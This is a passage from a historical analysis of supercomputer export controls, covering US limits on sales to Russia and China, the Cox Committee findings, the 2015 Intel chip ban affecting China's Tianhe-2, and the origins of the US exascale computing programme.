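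How much a delay matters depends on the work. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon, concluded that someone without a fast computer would run the program for longer or in less detail. On a machine half as fast, a two-day calculation takes about four days. A warhead designer can usually tolerate that delay, but a radar operator tracking a missile cannot wait. Arquilla's concern about conventional weapons was therefore stronger than the more familiar concern about nuclear design, although some of the most demanding radar work needed 32,000 MTOPS or more, well above the new limits.

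### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy wanted American computers for its weapons laboratories, but the US government rejected requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to supply them. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, astonished American officials by announcing that he had bought several from Silicon Graphics, the Californian company that by then owned Cray's firm. The press reported that the machines ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military buyers. Mikhailov said openly that they were for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

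The head of Silicon Graphics said Russian officials had told the company that the computers were for environmental science, and he admitted serious errors of judgement. The company could have learned what its customer really did from a 1995 Commerce Department directory or the laboratory's website. Congress's auditors calculated that linking the machines would give the laboratory 9,000 MTOPS, and possibly 14,000.

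Sixteen IBM computers also reached Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The US government first demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

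Russian officials said that under the nuclear test ban they needed better computers to keep their warheads safe and reliable, which was also the American justification for stockpile stewardship. American critics feared that the Russians would design new warheads, and nobody could tell from the machine's speed which side was right. This was a fairly pure example of the security dilemma, but fines and bargaining resolved it without any military threat. The case also showed how little the US government knew about such sales. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, told Congress that the government would probably not have known about them if Mikhailov hadn't boasted to the press.

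### Sales to China and the law of 1997

In April 1997 Reinsch told Congress that China had 47 American supercomputers. The month before, a Sun Microsystems computer had gone to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which McLoughlin and Fergusson describe as a weapons research facility of the Chinese army. A Hong Kong dealer had sold the machine to a Chinese scientific institute, but the buyer changed before delivery.

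China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military links. It later said that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company with ties to the military. Sun got its computer back that November.

The same month, Congress tightened the rules in its annual defence law. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If officials objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The department also had to check on such computers after delivery. To raise the notification level, the president had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the law as partly a response to the Cox Committee, but the House of Representatives did not create that committee until 1998.

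The checks achieved little in China, which had long refused them as a breach of its sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to some, but only for future deliveries and under conditions it set. By mid-November American officials had completed one check. A visit could confirm where a computer was, but not how it was used.

### The Cox Committee's evidence

The Cox Committee, which the House had asked to investigate transfers of American technology to China, published its report in May 1999. Its best evidence was on sales of computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS. Exporters had sent China 23 of these without licences in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and had notified the government of plans to send 434 more in the first nine months of 1998. Another 23 machines were licensed, for a possible total of 603, but the committee did not establish that every planned sale had gone ahead.

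The committee also reported that a Texas company, New World Transtechnology, had pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992. Commerce officials could not recall an American weapons laboratory ever applying for a licence to let foreign nationals use its fast computers. The laboratories did not rate their machines in MTOPS, and at one national laboratory foreign users had access to a machine well above the export threshold. These findings did not show that foreign visitors had run weapons programs.

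The committee's most serious claim was an inference. In its summary, it judged that China "has been using high performance computers for nuclear weapons applications", but in the chapter it said only that China was "almost certain" to use American machines this way. It reasoned that China had given up test explosions, that computers could partly replace them, and that China had bought suitable computers without allowing proper checks. It identified no Chinese weapons program seen running on an imported machine, and it acknowledged that information about China's military use of the computers was limited.

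The committee showed that China had a motive and an opportunity to use the computers for weapons work, but not that it had done so. The suspicion was reasonable, but China's likely gain was small. About 77% of the machines were below 4,000 MTOPS, and the fastest licensed ones reached 12,800, about an eightieth of what a full three-dimensional warhead model needed. The committee raised the possibility that the machines could still help China exploit stolen American designs without further tests.

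The Clinton administration agreed that computers for China should serve commercial purposes and that American officials needed to see how buyers used them. But it considered visiting every site wasteful, and it announced higher limits two months after the report appeared.

### Why the thresholds kept rising

A fixed limit on speed soon covers ordinary products. Suppose that ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months. After t months:

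speed = starting speed × 2^(t/18)

If the speed of ordinary computers doubles every 18 months, it grows about tenfold in five years. When an ordinary computer just reaches a limit of 7,000 MTOPS, its successor five years later will reach about 70,000. Officials therefore have to raise the limit tenfold every five years just to control the same class of machine. Even the six-month wait in the 1997 law was long enough for ordinary computers to become about 26% faster.

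The actual limits for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose slightly faster than this.

| Announced | Licence needed above, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about every 16 months over the whole period. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the fourth of these figures into effect. Separate limits for military buyers ended in 2000. The final increase reportedly came after Intel introduced its Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of these processors was rated at 190,000 MTOPS.

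Congress's auditors objected that officials raised the limits to match the computers on sale, without working out what military uses each increase would permit. In the terms of the Stanford studies, officials considered which computers they could control but neglected how much computing power dangerous work required. The law also did not define "widely available" or "controllable".

Industry's claim that strict limits would damage it is harder to assess. Licence applications to export computer equipment, technology and software to China totalled $35 million in the 2004 fiscal year, while American exports of computers and components worldwide totalled $24 billion in 2004. But by then the limit was so high that few sales needed a licence, so these figures don't show what the 1995 limits would have cost the industry.

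### Clusters of ordinary computers

By the late 1990s a buyer could link slower computers instead of waiting for faster ones, which the calculation above doesn't account for. Ten computers at a tenth of the limit have the same combined nominal speed as one at the limit, so a buyer could gain five years of progress immediately.

In April 1998 Los Alamos spent $150,000 to build a cluster called Avalon in four days from 70 ordinary processors. The processors averaged only about 540 MTOPS each, but the cluster was rated at 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the limit for a civilian buyer in China. Officials at Livermore told the Cox Committee that any country with the money could reach about 50,000 MTOPS, and that networking added only about 10% to the cost of a large system. One supplier of the necessary parts already had customers in 17 foreign countries, including China.

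Clusters were slower in practice than their ratings suggested. Programs on parallel computers typically reached 10–20% of peak speed, while a carefully adapted program on a Cray could reach 80–90%. If these percentages applied to MTOPS ratings, Avalon would deliver roughly 4,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, and a Cray C90 rated at 21,000 would deliver 17,000 to 19,000. Computer makers and government specialists mostly agreed at an October 1997 meeting that networks of workstations could not compete with well-designed supercomputers on many problems, and that writing software to get the most from the networks would take years.

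A cluster was much less useful than a Cray with the same MTOPS rating, which weakens the claim that clusters made control pointless. But it also meant that a single MTOPS limit was bound to be too strict for clusters or too lax for Crays. Buyers could also import a computer just under the limit and later add processors that were too slow to need a licence themselves.

### A new measure in 2006

Between December 2000 and April 2001, Congress's auditors, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all recommended abandoning MTOPS. The think tank also argued that no other number would work. Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls but that the 1997 law required him to keep them. The House rejected a repeal of that law by 217 to 207 in May 2003.

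The Wassenaar countries agreed on a replacement in December 2005, and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It gives extra weight to vector processors, the type in the classic Cray machines, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers:

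adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

Exports to tier 3 countries needed a licence if the computer's speed was above 0.75 "weighted teraflops". This measure added 0.9 times the combined peak speed of the computer's vector processors to 0.3 times that of its other processors, both in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). The weights roughly reflected how well the two types performed on real programs. A computer with only vector processors reached the limit at 0.83 teraflops, while a cluster of ordinary processors could go up to 2.5.

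The old formula had also counted operations on shorter numbers, which could overstate the performance of cheap processors on scientific work by up to a factor of two. The new formula left these operations out, which suited weapons simulation, but most AI work now depends on them.

This described the machines better, but the limit was still a fixed number. When officials chose it, they took into account that China already had clusters of ordinary processors on the TOP500 list. If ordinary computers kept doubling in speed every 18 months, the limit would have to reach 7.5 weighted teraflops by 2011 to cover the same class of machine.

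## China's Tianhe-2 and the US chip ban of 2015

Limits on the speed of complete computers did not stop China from buying ordinary American processors and linking tens of thousands of them. Tianhe-2, a machine built this way, became the fastest computer in the world in June 2013. Over the next two years, the US government moved from setting a speed limit for a whole country to refusing to let Intel, which made the processors, supply the organisations behind the machine.

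### American processors in a Chinese machine

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha that answers to both the education and defence ministries, built Tianhe-2 with the Chinese company Inspur. NUDT made China's first supercomputer in 1983 and later the first Chinese machines to do a billion, a trillion and a quadrillion operations per second, as Tsay recounts in *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (2013), an analysis the US Army helped fund.

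The National University of Defense Technology's (NUDT) Tianhe-1A took first place on the TOP500 list in November 2010. President Obama was referring to this machine when he told Congress in January 2011 that China had the world's fastest computer, though Stevens linked the remark to Tianhe-2. Tianhe-1A combined Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs, but Chinese researchers designed its interconnect, the network that carries data between processors. According to SIAM News, the interconnect was twice as fast as the commercial network in many other supercomputers. In a talk, NUDT (2015) listed Tianhe-1A machines at national supercomputing centres in Tianjin and Changsha.

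Tianhe-2 followed the same recipe on a larger scale. It had 16,000 nodes, each with two Xeons, Intel's standard server processor, and three Xeon Phis, which are accelerators with many simpler cores. That makes 32,000 Xeons and 48,000 Xeon Phis. Some reporters added the two counts together. Burt (2015), in *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*, gave the machine more than 80,000 12-core Xeons, and Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades* also has 80,000. That many 12-core chips would have only 960,000 cores, and Tianhe-2 had more than three times as many:

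32,000 × 12 + 48,000 × 57 = 3,120,000

The distinction matters for the ban because the Xeon Phis supplied nearly nine-tenths of Tianhe-2's theoretical speed. Chinese engineers made the interconnect, the operating system and the front-end processors, which pass users' jobs to the machine but add nothing to its computing power.

Tianhe-2 had a theoretical peak of 54.9 petaflops and reached 33.86 petaflops, or 62% of that peak, on the HPL benchmark. It drew 17.8 megawatts during the test, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2014). TOP500's *June 2013* (2013) noted that the machine had appeared two years earlier than outsiders expected. It ranked first on six consecutive TOP500 lists, until another Chinese machine, TaihuLight, overtook it in June 2016.

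Tianhe-2 cost 2.4 billion yuan, or about $390 million, by most accounts. Titan, the American machine it displaced, reportedly cost $100 million and was about half as fast, so Tianhe-2 cost roughly twice as much for its speed. Experts at the San Diego Supercomputer Center told Tsay that American makers could build an equally fast machine if someone paid for it. Intel may have wanted the order badly, since an item in TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* put its discount at nearly 70%, although Intel staff disputed this.

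According to Tsay, local governments matched money from a national research programme, so Guangzhou may have paid about half the cost, less than Stevens reported.

### Few users at first

NUDT moved Tianhe-2 from Changsha to the National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou, on the campus of Sun Yat-sen University. Trial operation began in April 2014. Stevens's figures for June 2014, 120 clients and 34% of capacity, come from the South China Morning Post's *China's world-beating supercomputer fails to impress some potential clients*. HPCwire (2014) took the 34% figure from the same newspaper, so that figure has only one source. The client count is better supported, because Xinhua (2014), the state news agency, attributed it to the science ministry.

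These numbers cover about three months of trials, and most large machines start slowly, but the clients' complaints suggest deeper problems. The electricity bill, which users had to cover, came to between 400,000 and 600,000 yuan a day ($65,000 to $100,000). Users also had to write their own programs, which Chi Xuebin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said would take some of them years, or even a decade. A professor of automobile engineering compared using the machine to chasing a chicken with an axe after its builders suggested that it could help China's car industry.

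The government's own software targets show how hard it was to use so many cores at once. Engineers measure this with parallel efficiency:

parallel efficiency = (speed on many cores ÷ speed on one core) ÷ number of cores

China's national research programme aimed to produce software that could run on 300,000 cores with at least 30% efficiency. Software that just met this target would run 90,000 times as fast as on one core and use less than a tenth of Tianhe-2's cores. China spent less than 10% of its supercomputing money on software in 2012, while the American software budget was about a third of the hardware budget.

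Even so, a third of Tianhe-2 was about four times as fast as all of Tianhe-1A, which left plenty of capacity for a few demanding military users with good software of their own.

### From a notice to Intel to the Entity List

NUDT planned to roughly double Tianhe-2's peak speed in 2015, to between 100 and 110 petaflops, using Knights Landing, Intel's next Xeon Phi. According to Silicon UK, Intel told the US authorities about the plan.

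In August 2014 the US Commerce Department notified Intel that it needed an export licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain supercomputer projects with Inspur. Intel applied, and the department refused. An Intel spokesman said the refusal came in late autumn 2014, according to China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Stevens and others date the refusal to April 2015, when the press learned of it.

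On 18 February 2015, the Commerce Department publicly added NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List, its list of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive specified US goods. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on this list. They can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

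The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) gives the committee's case against the four in two sentences. The committee first wrote that NUDT had used American processors and boards to produce Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which nobody disputed and which Intel and NUDT had both advertised. It then wrote that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It did not name a weapons program, a date or a user, and the notice does not mention China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics.

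The rules require "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, but they do not require the committee to publish them. The committee may have had secret evidence. The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015) reports that the committee did not reply when The Register asked for its reasons. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* quotes an employee of the Guangzhou centre as saying that the centre was "not very clear on this situation".

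Unlike the old limits on speed, the measure covered every item under US export rules, so even a slow office computer for the Guangzhou centre might need a licence. But it applied only to the four organisations, and other Chinese buyers could still order the same Xeons. The committee promised to judge each application from the four on its merits, while it told seven people and firms listed the same day, for supporting a militant group in Afghanistan and Pakistan, to expect refusal. The measure was therefore not formally a complete ban, but Intel had already applied for a licence without success.

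### Was the nuclear claim true?

The notice's legal phrase "nuclear explosive activities" is broad. It covers research on nuclear weapons and their maintenance, as well as their design and testing. Chinese scientists would be engaged in such activities if they used Tianhe-2 to check whether an old warhead still worked. Similar work by American scientists at Livermore would also count if the rule applied to them.

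There are good reasons to suspect such work. A military university built both machines, and its earlier supercomputers had served the state for three decades. China had stopped nuclear testing in 1996, so it had the same motive as the United States to use simulations. Tsay wrote that Tianhe-1A was "purportedly" in use for military purposes and intelligence work, although his source was a short profile of the team that built it.

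Tsay also found that the national software programme had eight priority areas, and the first on his list was the simulation of fusion and fission. The others included aircraft, spacecraft and electromagnetic fields, all of which matter to armed forces. But every area, including animation and drug research, received the same 10 million yuan. Reactor engineers and fusion power researchers also simulate nuclear reactions, so the fusion and fission priority does not prove that anyone was designing warheads.

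The known workload was mostly civilian. Users of Tianhe-2 designed railways, simulated earthquakes and studied genes, and Xinhua also reported work on the C919 airliner and the city's online services. Secret jobs might not appear in such a list. The centres were also fairly open. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, describe a tour of Chinese computing sites in summer 2011 that included the Tianjin centre, with people from NUDT present. A government would be less likely to allow such a visit to a site reserved for work on its own warheads, though the tour took place years before the listing.

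Armasu, in *U.S. Government Restricting Supercomputer Chip Exports To China*, found the stated reason for the ban strange because China already had nuclear weapons. But China's arsenal makes that reason more plausible, because fast computers are most useful to countries that already have warheads and test data. His objection is stronger as a criticism of the ban's purpose, since the ban could not keep China from becoming a nuclear power. He suspected that the US government was retaliating for Chinese demands to see American companies' source code, but gave no evidence for this.

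In the next official account, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), officials wrote that the machines were "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities". This clarified only that they meant calculations. Four years after the ban, they had still published no evidence for this belief.

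More detailed material surfaced in February 2026, when an account called FlamingChina posted samples of what it said were more than 10 petabytes of data stolen from the Tianjin centre. According to *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* (Yee, 2026), the samples appeared to include documents marked "secret" and renderings of bombs and missiles. CNN could not verify where the files came from, but several experts who examined the samples thought they were genuine. If they are, the centre did military work alongside jobs for its more than 6,000 clients. The reported samples concern conventional weapons, though, and the seller's mention of "fusion simulation" is as ambiguous as the heading in the software programme. The files also contain little information about what ran on Tianhe-1A before 2015.

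Military use of at least one of the centres is therefore likely, and nuclear use is plausible but unproven. Even if the committee was right, refusing the upgrade could have achieved little. According to an American estimate from the 1990s, Tianhe-1A was already more than 2,000 times as fast as a full three-dimensional warhead model required, and Tianhe-2 some 34,000 times as fast. Both machines kept running after the ban. China was more likely to be short of test data and good software, which Intel did not sell, than of computing power.

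### China's own export limits

On 15 August 2015 China began requiring licences to export supercomputer hardware that could reach at least 8 teraflops. Sellers had to give details of the product and the customer, and faced civil or criminal penalties if they did not. The government cited national security and the need to protect its technology industry.

Stevens treated this as a reply to the American ban. The timing fits, but the same announcement restricted drones, which had nothing to do with Intel, so China may have been tightening its export rules more generally. He also wrote that Tianhe-2 was the only Chinese machine fast enough to come under the limit, which is wrong. NUDT gave Tianhe-1A's speed as 2.67 petaflops, more than 300 times the limit, and just four of the accelerators that NUDT later put into Tianhe-2 would have exceeded it. The brief is unreliable with large numbers elsewhere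 too. It puts the budget request for one US computing programme at $442 billion, in a year when the request for the entire Energy Department was about $30 billion.

Stevens's mistake made China's export limit look like a symbolic move concerning a single machine, when on paper it covered a broad class of equipment. In practice the limit probably hurt few foreign buyers because, as Stevens observed, China exported few supercomputers. The United States did not depend on them. China could restrict its own exports, but it had no equivalent of the Xeon Phi to withhold.

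### A late upgrade with a Chinese chip

In July 2015 NUDT announced that it would upgrade Tianhe-2 with its own accelerator. The Next Platform reported that the upgrade was already behind schedule and would probably arrive the following year. But by September 2017 engineers had finished only about a quarter of the work and hoped to complete the rest by November, according to HPCwire (2017). The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, entered the TOP500 in June 2018 with an HPL speed of 61.4 petaflops.

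| Version of Tianhe-2 | Accelerator | Theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|
| Built in 2013 | Intel Xeon Phi (Knights Corner) | 54.9 petaflops |
| Planned for 2015 | Intel Xeon Phi (Knights Landing) | 100–110 petaflops |
| Upgraded from 2017 | NUDT Matrix-2000 | 94.97 petaflops |

The ban therefore delayed the upgrade by roughly two years and may have reduced the machine's final speed by up to 15 petaflops. Some of this delay might have happened anyway, because large computers are often late. If two-thirds of the machine was still unused by then, as in June 2014, few users would have noticed the loss.

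Several commentators had expected even less effect. Stevens pointed out that China could buy ordinary Intel chips on the world market, and a market analyst quoted by Electronics360 thought that a shell company could easily buy Xeons and ship them to China. NUDT did keep buying American goods. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security found that NUDT had used four unlisted addresses and another name, largely its Chinese name in Latin letters. But the upgrade required tens of thousands of new accelerators from a single maker, and an order of that size is hard to hide. NUDT's decision to wait for its own chip suggests that the ban stopped large orders even if small ones got through.

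It is less clear whether the ban also sped up China's development of its own chips. Jack Dongarra of the TOP500 predicted that it would, in an interview in Daily Sun's *Experts blast U.S. for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China*. Horst Simon, the deputy director of a US national laboratory, agreed and warned that foreign customers would come to see American manufacturers as less reliable. Two years later, The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) stated outright that the Matrix-2000 existed because the United States had stopped shipments of the Xeon Phi.

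China had wanted to replace foreign processors long before the ban. In 2010 the Chinese press reported that Tianhe-2 would be entirely domestic. NUDT already had its own line of processors, but in 2013 they were good enough only for the machine's front end. In May 2014, three months before the notice to Intel, the engineer Wu Hequan warned that reliance on imported chips was a security risk. TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors throughout, took first place only 16 months after the listing, too soon for the ban to have prompted its design.

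But the ban does seem to have decided which chip went into Tianhe-2. NUDT had planned to use an Intel part, as Feldman confirmed in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (2017), but switched to another after the US refused the sale. This is unusually direct evidence that one government's action altered the other side's programme. However, because the US refused a sale rather than building a faster computer, the episode is better evidence of a trade conflict than of an arms race in the strict sense.

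The Matrix-2000 could reach 2.458 teraflops in double precision, more than twice as much as the Xeon Phi it replaced, though somewhat less than Knights Landing. It handled 64-bit and 32-bit numbers but not 16-bit ones, according to WikiChip, so it suited physics simulation much better than AI. The ban had pushed NUDT to replace the machine's most important American component, but the upgraded machine kept the Intel Xeons it already had.

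For Intel, the lost sale was small. Tianhe-2 had cost $390 million in total, while Intel earned about $10 billion a year in China. The week the ban became public, Intel won a $200 million contract with Cray to build a supercomputer for the US Energy Department. Michael Hayden, who had run the National Security Agency from 1999, wrote that same month that a healthy American computer industry had mattered more to his agency than a lead in MTOPS over any particular country. The Register used this as an argument against the ban, but Hayden was describing limits that shut American firms out of entire markets. A rule aimed at four customers did much less damage of that kind. The greater commercial risk was the one Simon had described, that other Chinese buyers would act before they were listed too.

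Stevens had a different concern. He predicted that Tianhe-2 would become more opaque and that cutting ties between American and Chinese engineers would leave each side knowing less about the other. This did not happen quickly. In September 2017 Dongarra attended the conference in China where NUDT presented the upgrade, and he published a detailed report on the machine, including the chip that had replaced Intel's.

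## The US National Strategic Computing Initiative and the exascale programme

On 29 July 2015, five months after the Commerce Department's listing restricted chip sales for Tianhe-2, President Obama signed Executive Order 13702, which created the National Strategic Computing Initiative. The initiative was a plan to coordinate the supercomputer work of ten federal agencies, and its best-known goal was an exascale machine. The Diplomat's *US to Challenge China for World’s Fastest Supercomputer* presented the order as Obama's attempt to win back first place. But American scientists and officials had been discussing exascale computing for at least seven years by then, and some had argued against racing at all.

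### Early plans and a warning

Japan's Earth Simulator, which dates from 2002, was the first foreign supercomputer to worry American planners. In *Current State of HPC in the United States*, Simon (2010) described it as the backdrop to a 2004 National Academies study and a federal task force. He credited their recommendations with shaping American supercomputing for the rest of the decade.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then asked a panel of experts how to build a practical exaflop machine, which it hoped to have by 2015. The engineer who assembled the panel recalled in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that its 278-page report was "rather glum". The experts thought such a machine could not be built by 2015 and might not be possible in the foreseeable future. They finished in 2008, two years before a Chinese machine first led the TOP500.

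That machine, Tianhe-1A, took first place as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology was finishing a review of federal computing research. In *Designing a Digital Future*, published in December 2010, the council wrote that it would be imprudent to fall far behind other countries on tests with practical value. But it thought focusing on a clear lead in operations per second was probably not in the national interest. It warned that such an "arms race" could be very costly and take money from the basic research that might let the United States "leapfrog" its rivals. David Shaw, who helped lead the review, called it "an arms race we don't really find beneficial", according to the Computing Research Association's *PCAST Finds IT R&D Critical to U.S. Competitiveness* (2011).

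The council also advised against replacing the TOP500 with a better ranking. The government's computing needs had become so varied that no fixed set of numbers could cover them. For a particular job, agencies could still set goals such as a program's running time or a machine's power use.

The council still wanted the United States to compete. It wrote that the country could not afford "to ride in the tailwind of other countries", and its reasons included defence and the sifting of intelligence data. It objected to paying heavily for a lead on a poor measure. It also noted that the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft already outperformed the fastest scientific supercomputers by some important measures. If so, the speed of the government's largest machine was already a poor guide to a country's computing power in 2010.

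### The Net Assessment of 2012

In the spring of 2012 a working group of intelligence analysts, computing specialists and defence officials compared American supercomputing with that of other countries. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released their Net Assessment in November 2023, with some passages removed.

The group found that the United States still led by many measures, including its software and trained staff, but risked losing that lead. It saw this as a military concern because the country relied on supercomputers to maintain its nuclear stockpile and a growing number of advanced conventional weapons, and would increasingly need such computers for cyber defence. The group called usable exascale machines "critically important" for understanding complicated systems under extreme conditions.

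Much of the assessment is about industry, though. It describes how Boeing used simulation to design its 787 airliner faster, and warns that other countries might one day refuse to sell the United States the best components, a restriction that the United States itself imposed on China within three years.

In its assessment, the group described China as a rising competitor that had not yet caught up. It quoted Hu Weiwu, a Chinese chip designer, who said in March 2011 that Chinese chips would take another decade to meet the needs of the domestic market. The group thought that the United States knew enough to build an exascale-capable machine by 2018, but that a usable one would require significant investment.

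The assessment has weaknesses as evidence of a military need. Industry representatives attended the three-day meeting that helped to shape it, and it recommended long-term partnerships to keep American suppliers financially sound. It described American investment as stagnant or declining but acknowledged that the United States was clearly the largest investor. It put an exascale machine at about 1,000 times the power of any existing computer, although such a machine would have been only 50 times as fast as Livermore's Sequoia, which already had a peak of 20 petaflops.

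### JASON and the weapons laboratories

The Energy Department also asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, about the obstacles to exascale and the consequences of not building such a machine by about 2020. JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) identifies electricity as perhaps the most serious obstacle. The calculation is simple:

power = operations per second × energy per operation

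A computer performing 10^18 operations per second draws one megawatt for each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) that an operation uses. The department's limit of about 20 megawatts therefore allowed about 20 picojoules per operation. With the technology of 2013, fetching one 64-bit number from memory for every operation would have taken 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. JASON expected this to fall only to 320 megawatts by 2020, 16 times the limit. Even if the arithmetic used no power, programs would have to perform at least 16 operations on each number they fetched to stay within the limit, and many weapons programs do not reuse numbers that heavily.

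Memory was also growing too slowly.

| | Petascale machine | Exascale target | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 2 petaflops | 1,000 petaflops | 500-fold |
| Memory | 0.3 petabytes | 50 petabytes | 167-fold |
| Simultaneous strands of a program | 225,000 | 1 billion | 4,400-fold |

A finer simulation grid needs more memory as well as more speed, so scientists could not use all the extra speed to add detail. The machine, with up to a million processors and about 100 million memory chips, might also run for only tens of minutes between failures unless engineers made it much more resilient.

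JASON thought that a machine with a peak of one exaflop would probably become feasible between 2019 and 2023, but that it might not suit many of the department's programs. It advised the department to drop the 2020 target and work on memory, energy use and reliability, using smaller machines as intermediate goals. It found no threshold at which national security work would require exascale, and did not foresee significant harm to national security if the department missed the 2020 target.

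A month later, Dona Crawford, who ran computing at Livermore, presented the weapons laboratories' case to a House subcommittee. Her written testimony, *Exascale Computing Challenges and Opportunities* (Crawford, 2013), estimated how much computing speed different kinds of stockpile work would need.

| Work | Exaflops needed |
|---|---|
| Assessing warheads in detailed three-dimensional simulations | 0.5–10 |
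| Simulating ageing materials and new manufacturing methods | 0.5–100 |
| Adding advanced safety and security features | At least 10–100 |
| Understanding boost, which raises the yield of a warhead's fission stage | 10–100 |
| Running 1,000 to 100,000 simulations for a refurbished warhead | 10–1,000 |

Crawford and JASON disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because she described long-term needs while JASON considered a deadline. Her figures support JASON's view that one exaflop was not a natural threshold, since three of the five kinds of work start at ten exaflops. Laboratories could also run the larger jobs for longer on a slower machine, if the jobs fitted in memory.

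JASON is more credible than Crawford on urgency, because her laboratory stood to receive one of the machines. Her argument for public money was stronger. She said that computer makers would otherwise have designed for business customers and later for games, and that the government had to pay for machines that suited weapons simulation. JASON also wanted continued investment, so they disagreed mainly about what to buy and when.

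### "Machines can serve as weapons"

On 18 June 2013, the week Tianhe-2 took first place, IBM hosted a forum for members of the House of Representatives on "cognitive computing", its name for systems that learn from large amounts of data. Most of the examples were peaceful. According to the Computing Research Association's *IBM Hosts “Cognitive Computing” Panel to Discuss Power of Supercomputers* (2013), an IBM vice president showed how one such system could predict where falling trees would bring down power lines in a storm.

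Selmer Bringsjord, who chaired the cognitive science department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, spoke about defence instead. Computerworld reported his warning that falling behind in supercomputing would have "devastating" consequences. He said the situation would be very dark if the country lost its ability to build the smartest machines, "because machines can serve as weapons".

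This is an early statement of a now common argument, and each of its steps is open to question. The argument is that fast computers make AI more capable, capable AI brings military power, and a country therefore cannot let a rival take the lead in computing.

Bringsjord's own remarks weaken the first one. He said the United States was pre-eminent in intelligent software, although China had the fastest computer, so a lead in hardware did not guarantee a lead in AI. He also called the brain "existing proof of the power of supercomputing". But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, a millionth of the power allowed for an exascale machine. The brain proves that intelligence is physically possible, but its low power use suggests that design may matter more than size. Bringsjord may have partly agreed, since he hoped that the brain would inspire new engineering strategies. Representative Randy Hultgren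 of Illinois also compared supercomputers to the brain. In the Congressional Record's *American Super Computing Leadership Act* (2015), he described exascale as "close to the speed of the human brain", although estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously.

The argument also depends on AI coming from the kind of machine at the top of the TOP500. The president's advisers had already pointed to the huge data centres of internet companies, and companies later owned most of the computing used for AI. A government could therefore win the exascale race and still trail in AI behind a country where the leading AI companies were based.

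A system that can suggest medical treatments becomes a weapon only after armed forces find a use for it and trust it enough to deploy it. "Can serve" does not specify how often this would happen or how much difference it would make. Bringsjord also considered only the danger of a Chinese lead. If smart machines are weapons, China had just as much reason to fear an American exascale programme, which could worsen the security dilemma. Neither account of the forum mentions anyone raising this problem.

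Bringsjord was right that computing power would matter a great deal to AI, at a time when few politicians were thinking about it. Less than three years earlier, the president's advisers had described machine learning as "still in its infancy". But Bringsjord was speaking at an event hosted by a supercomputer maker, while Hultgren was preparing a bill to create an exascale programme. A source told Computerworld that supporters would seek about $200 million a year, though researchers had told Congress that the country needed at least $400 million.

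### Executive Order 13702

Obama's order, printed in Federal Register's *Creating a National Strategic Computing Initiative* (2015), opens with two purposes, economic competitiveness and scientific discovery. It set five objectives:

- Speed up delivery of a "capable" exascale computer with about 100 times the performance of existing 10-petaflop systems.
- Bring the technology for simulation closer to the technology for analysing large amounts of data.
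- Find a way, within 15 years, to keep improving computers after conventional chips reach their limits.
- Strengthen everything that supercomputers depend on, including networks, software and trained staff.
- Share the benefits of the research among government, industry and universities.

Only the exascale objective sets a speed, which is a hundred times 10 petaflops, or one exaflop. The order calls for this improvement "across a range of applications representing government needs", which is harder than reaching an exaflop on HPL and follows the 2010 advice to judge computers by useful work.

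The order divided the work among ten agencies.

| Role | Agencies | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Energy Department, Defense Department, National Science Foundation | Develop and deliver the next generation of supercomputing |
| Research | Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, National Institute of Standards and Technology | Study alternatives to today's chips and ways to measure them |
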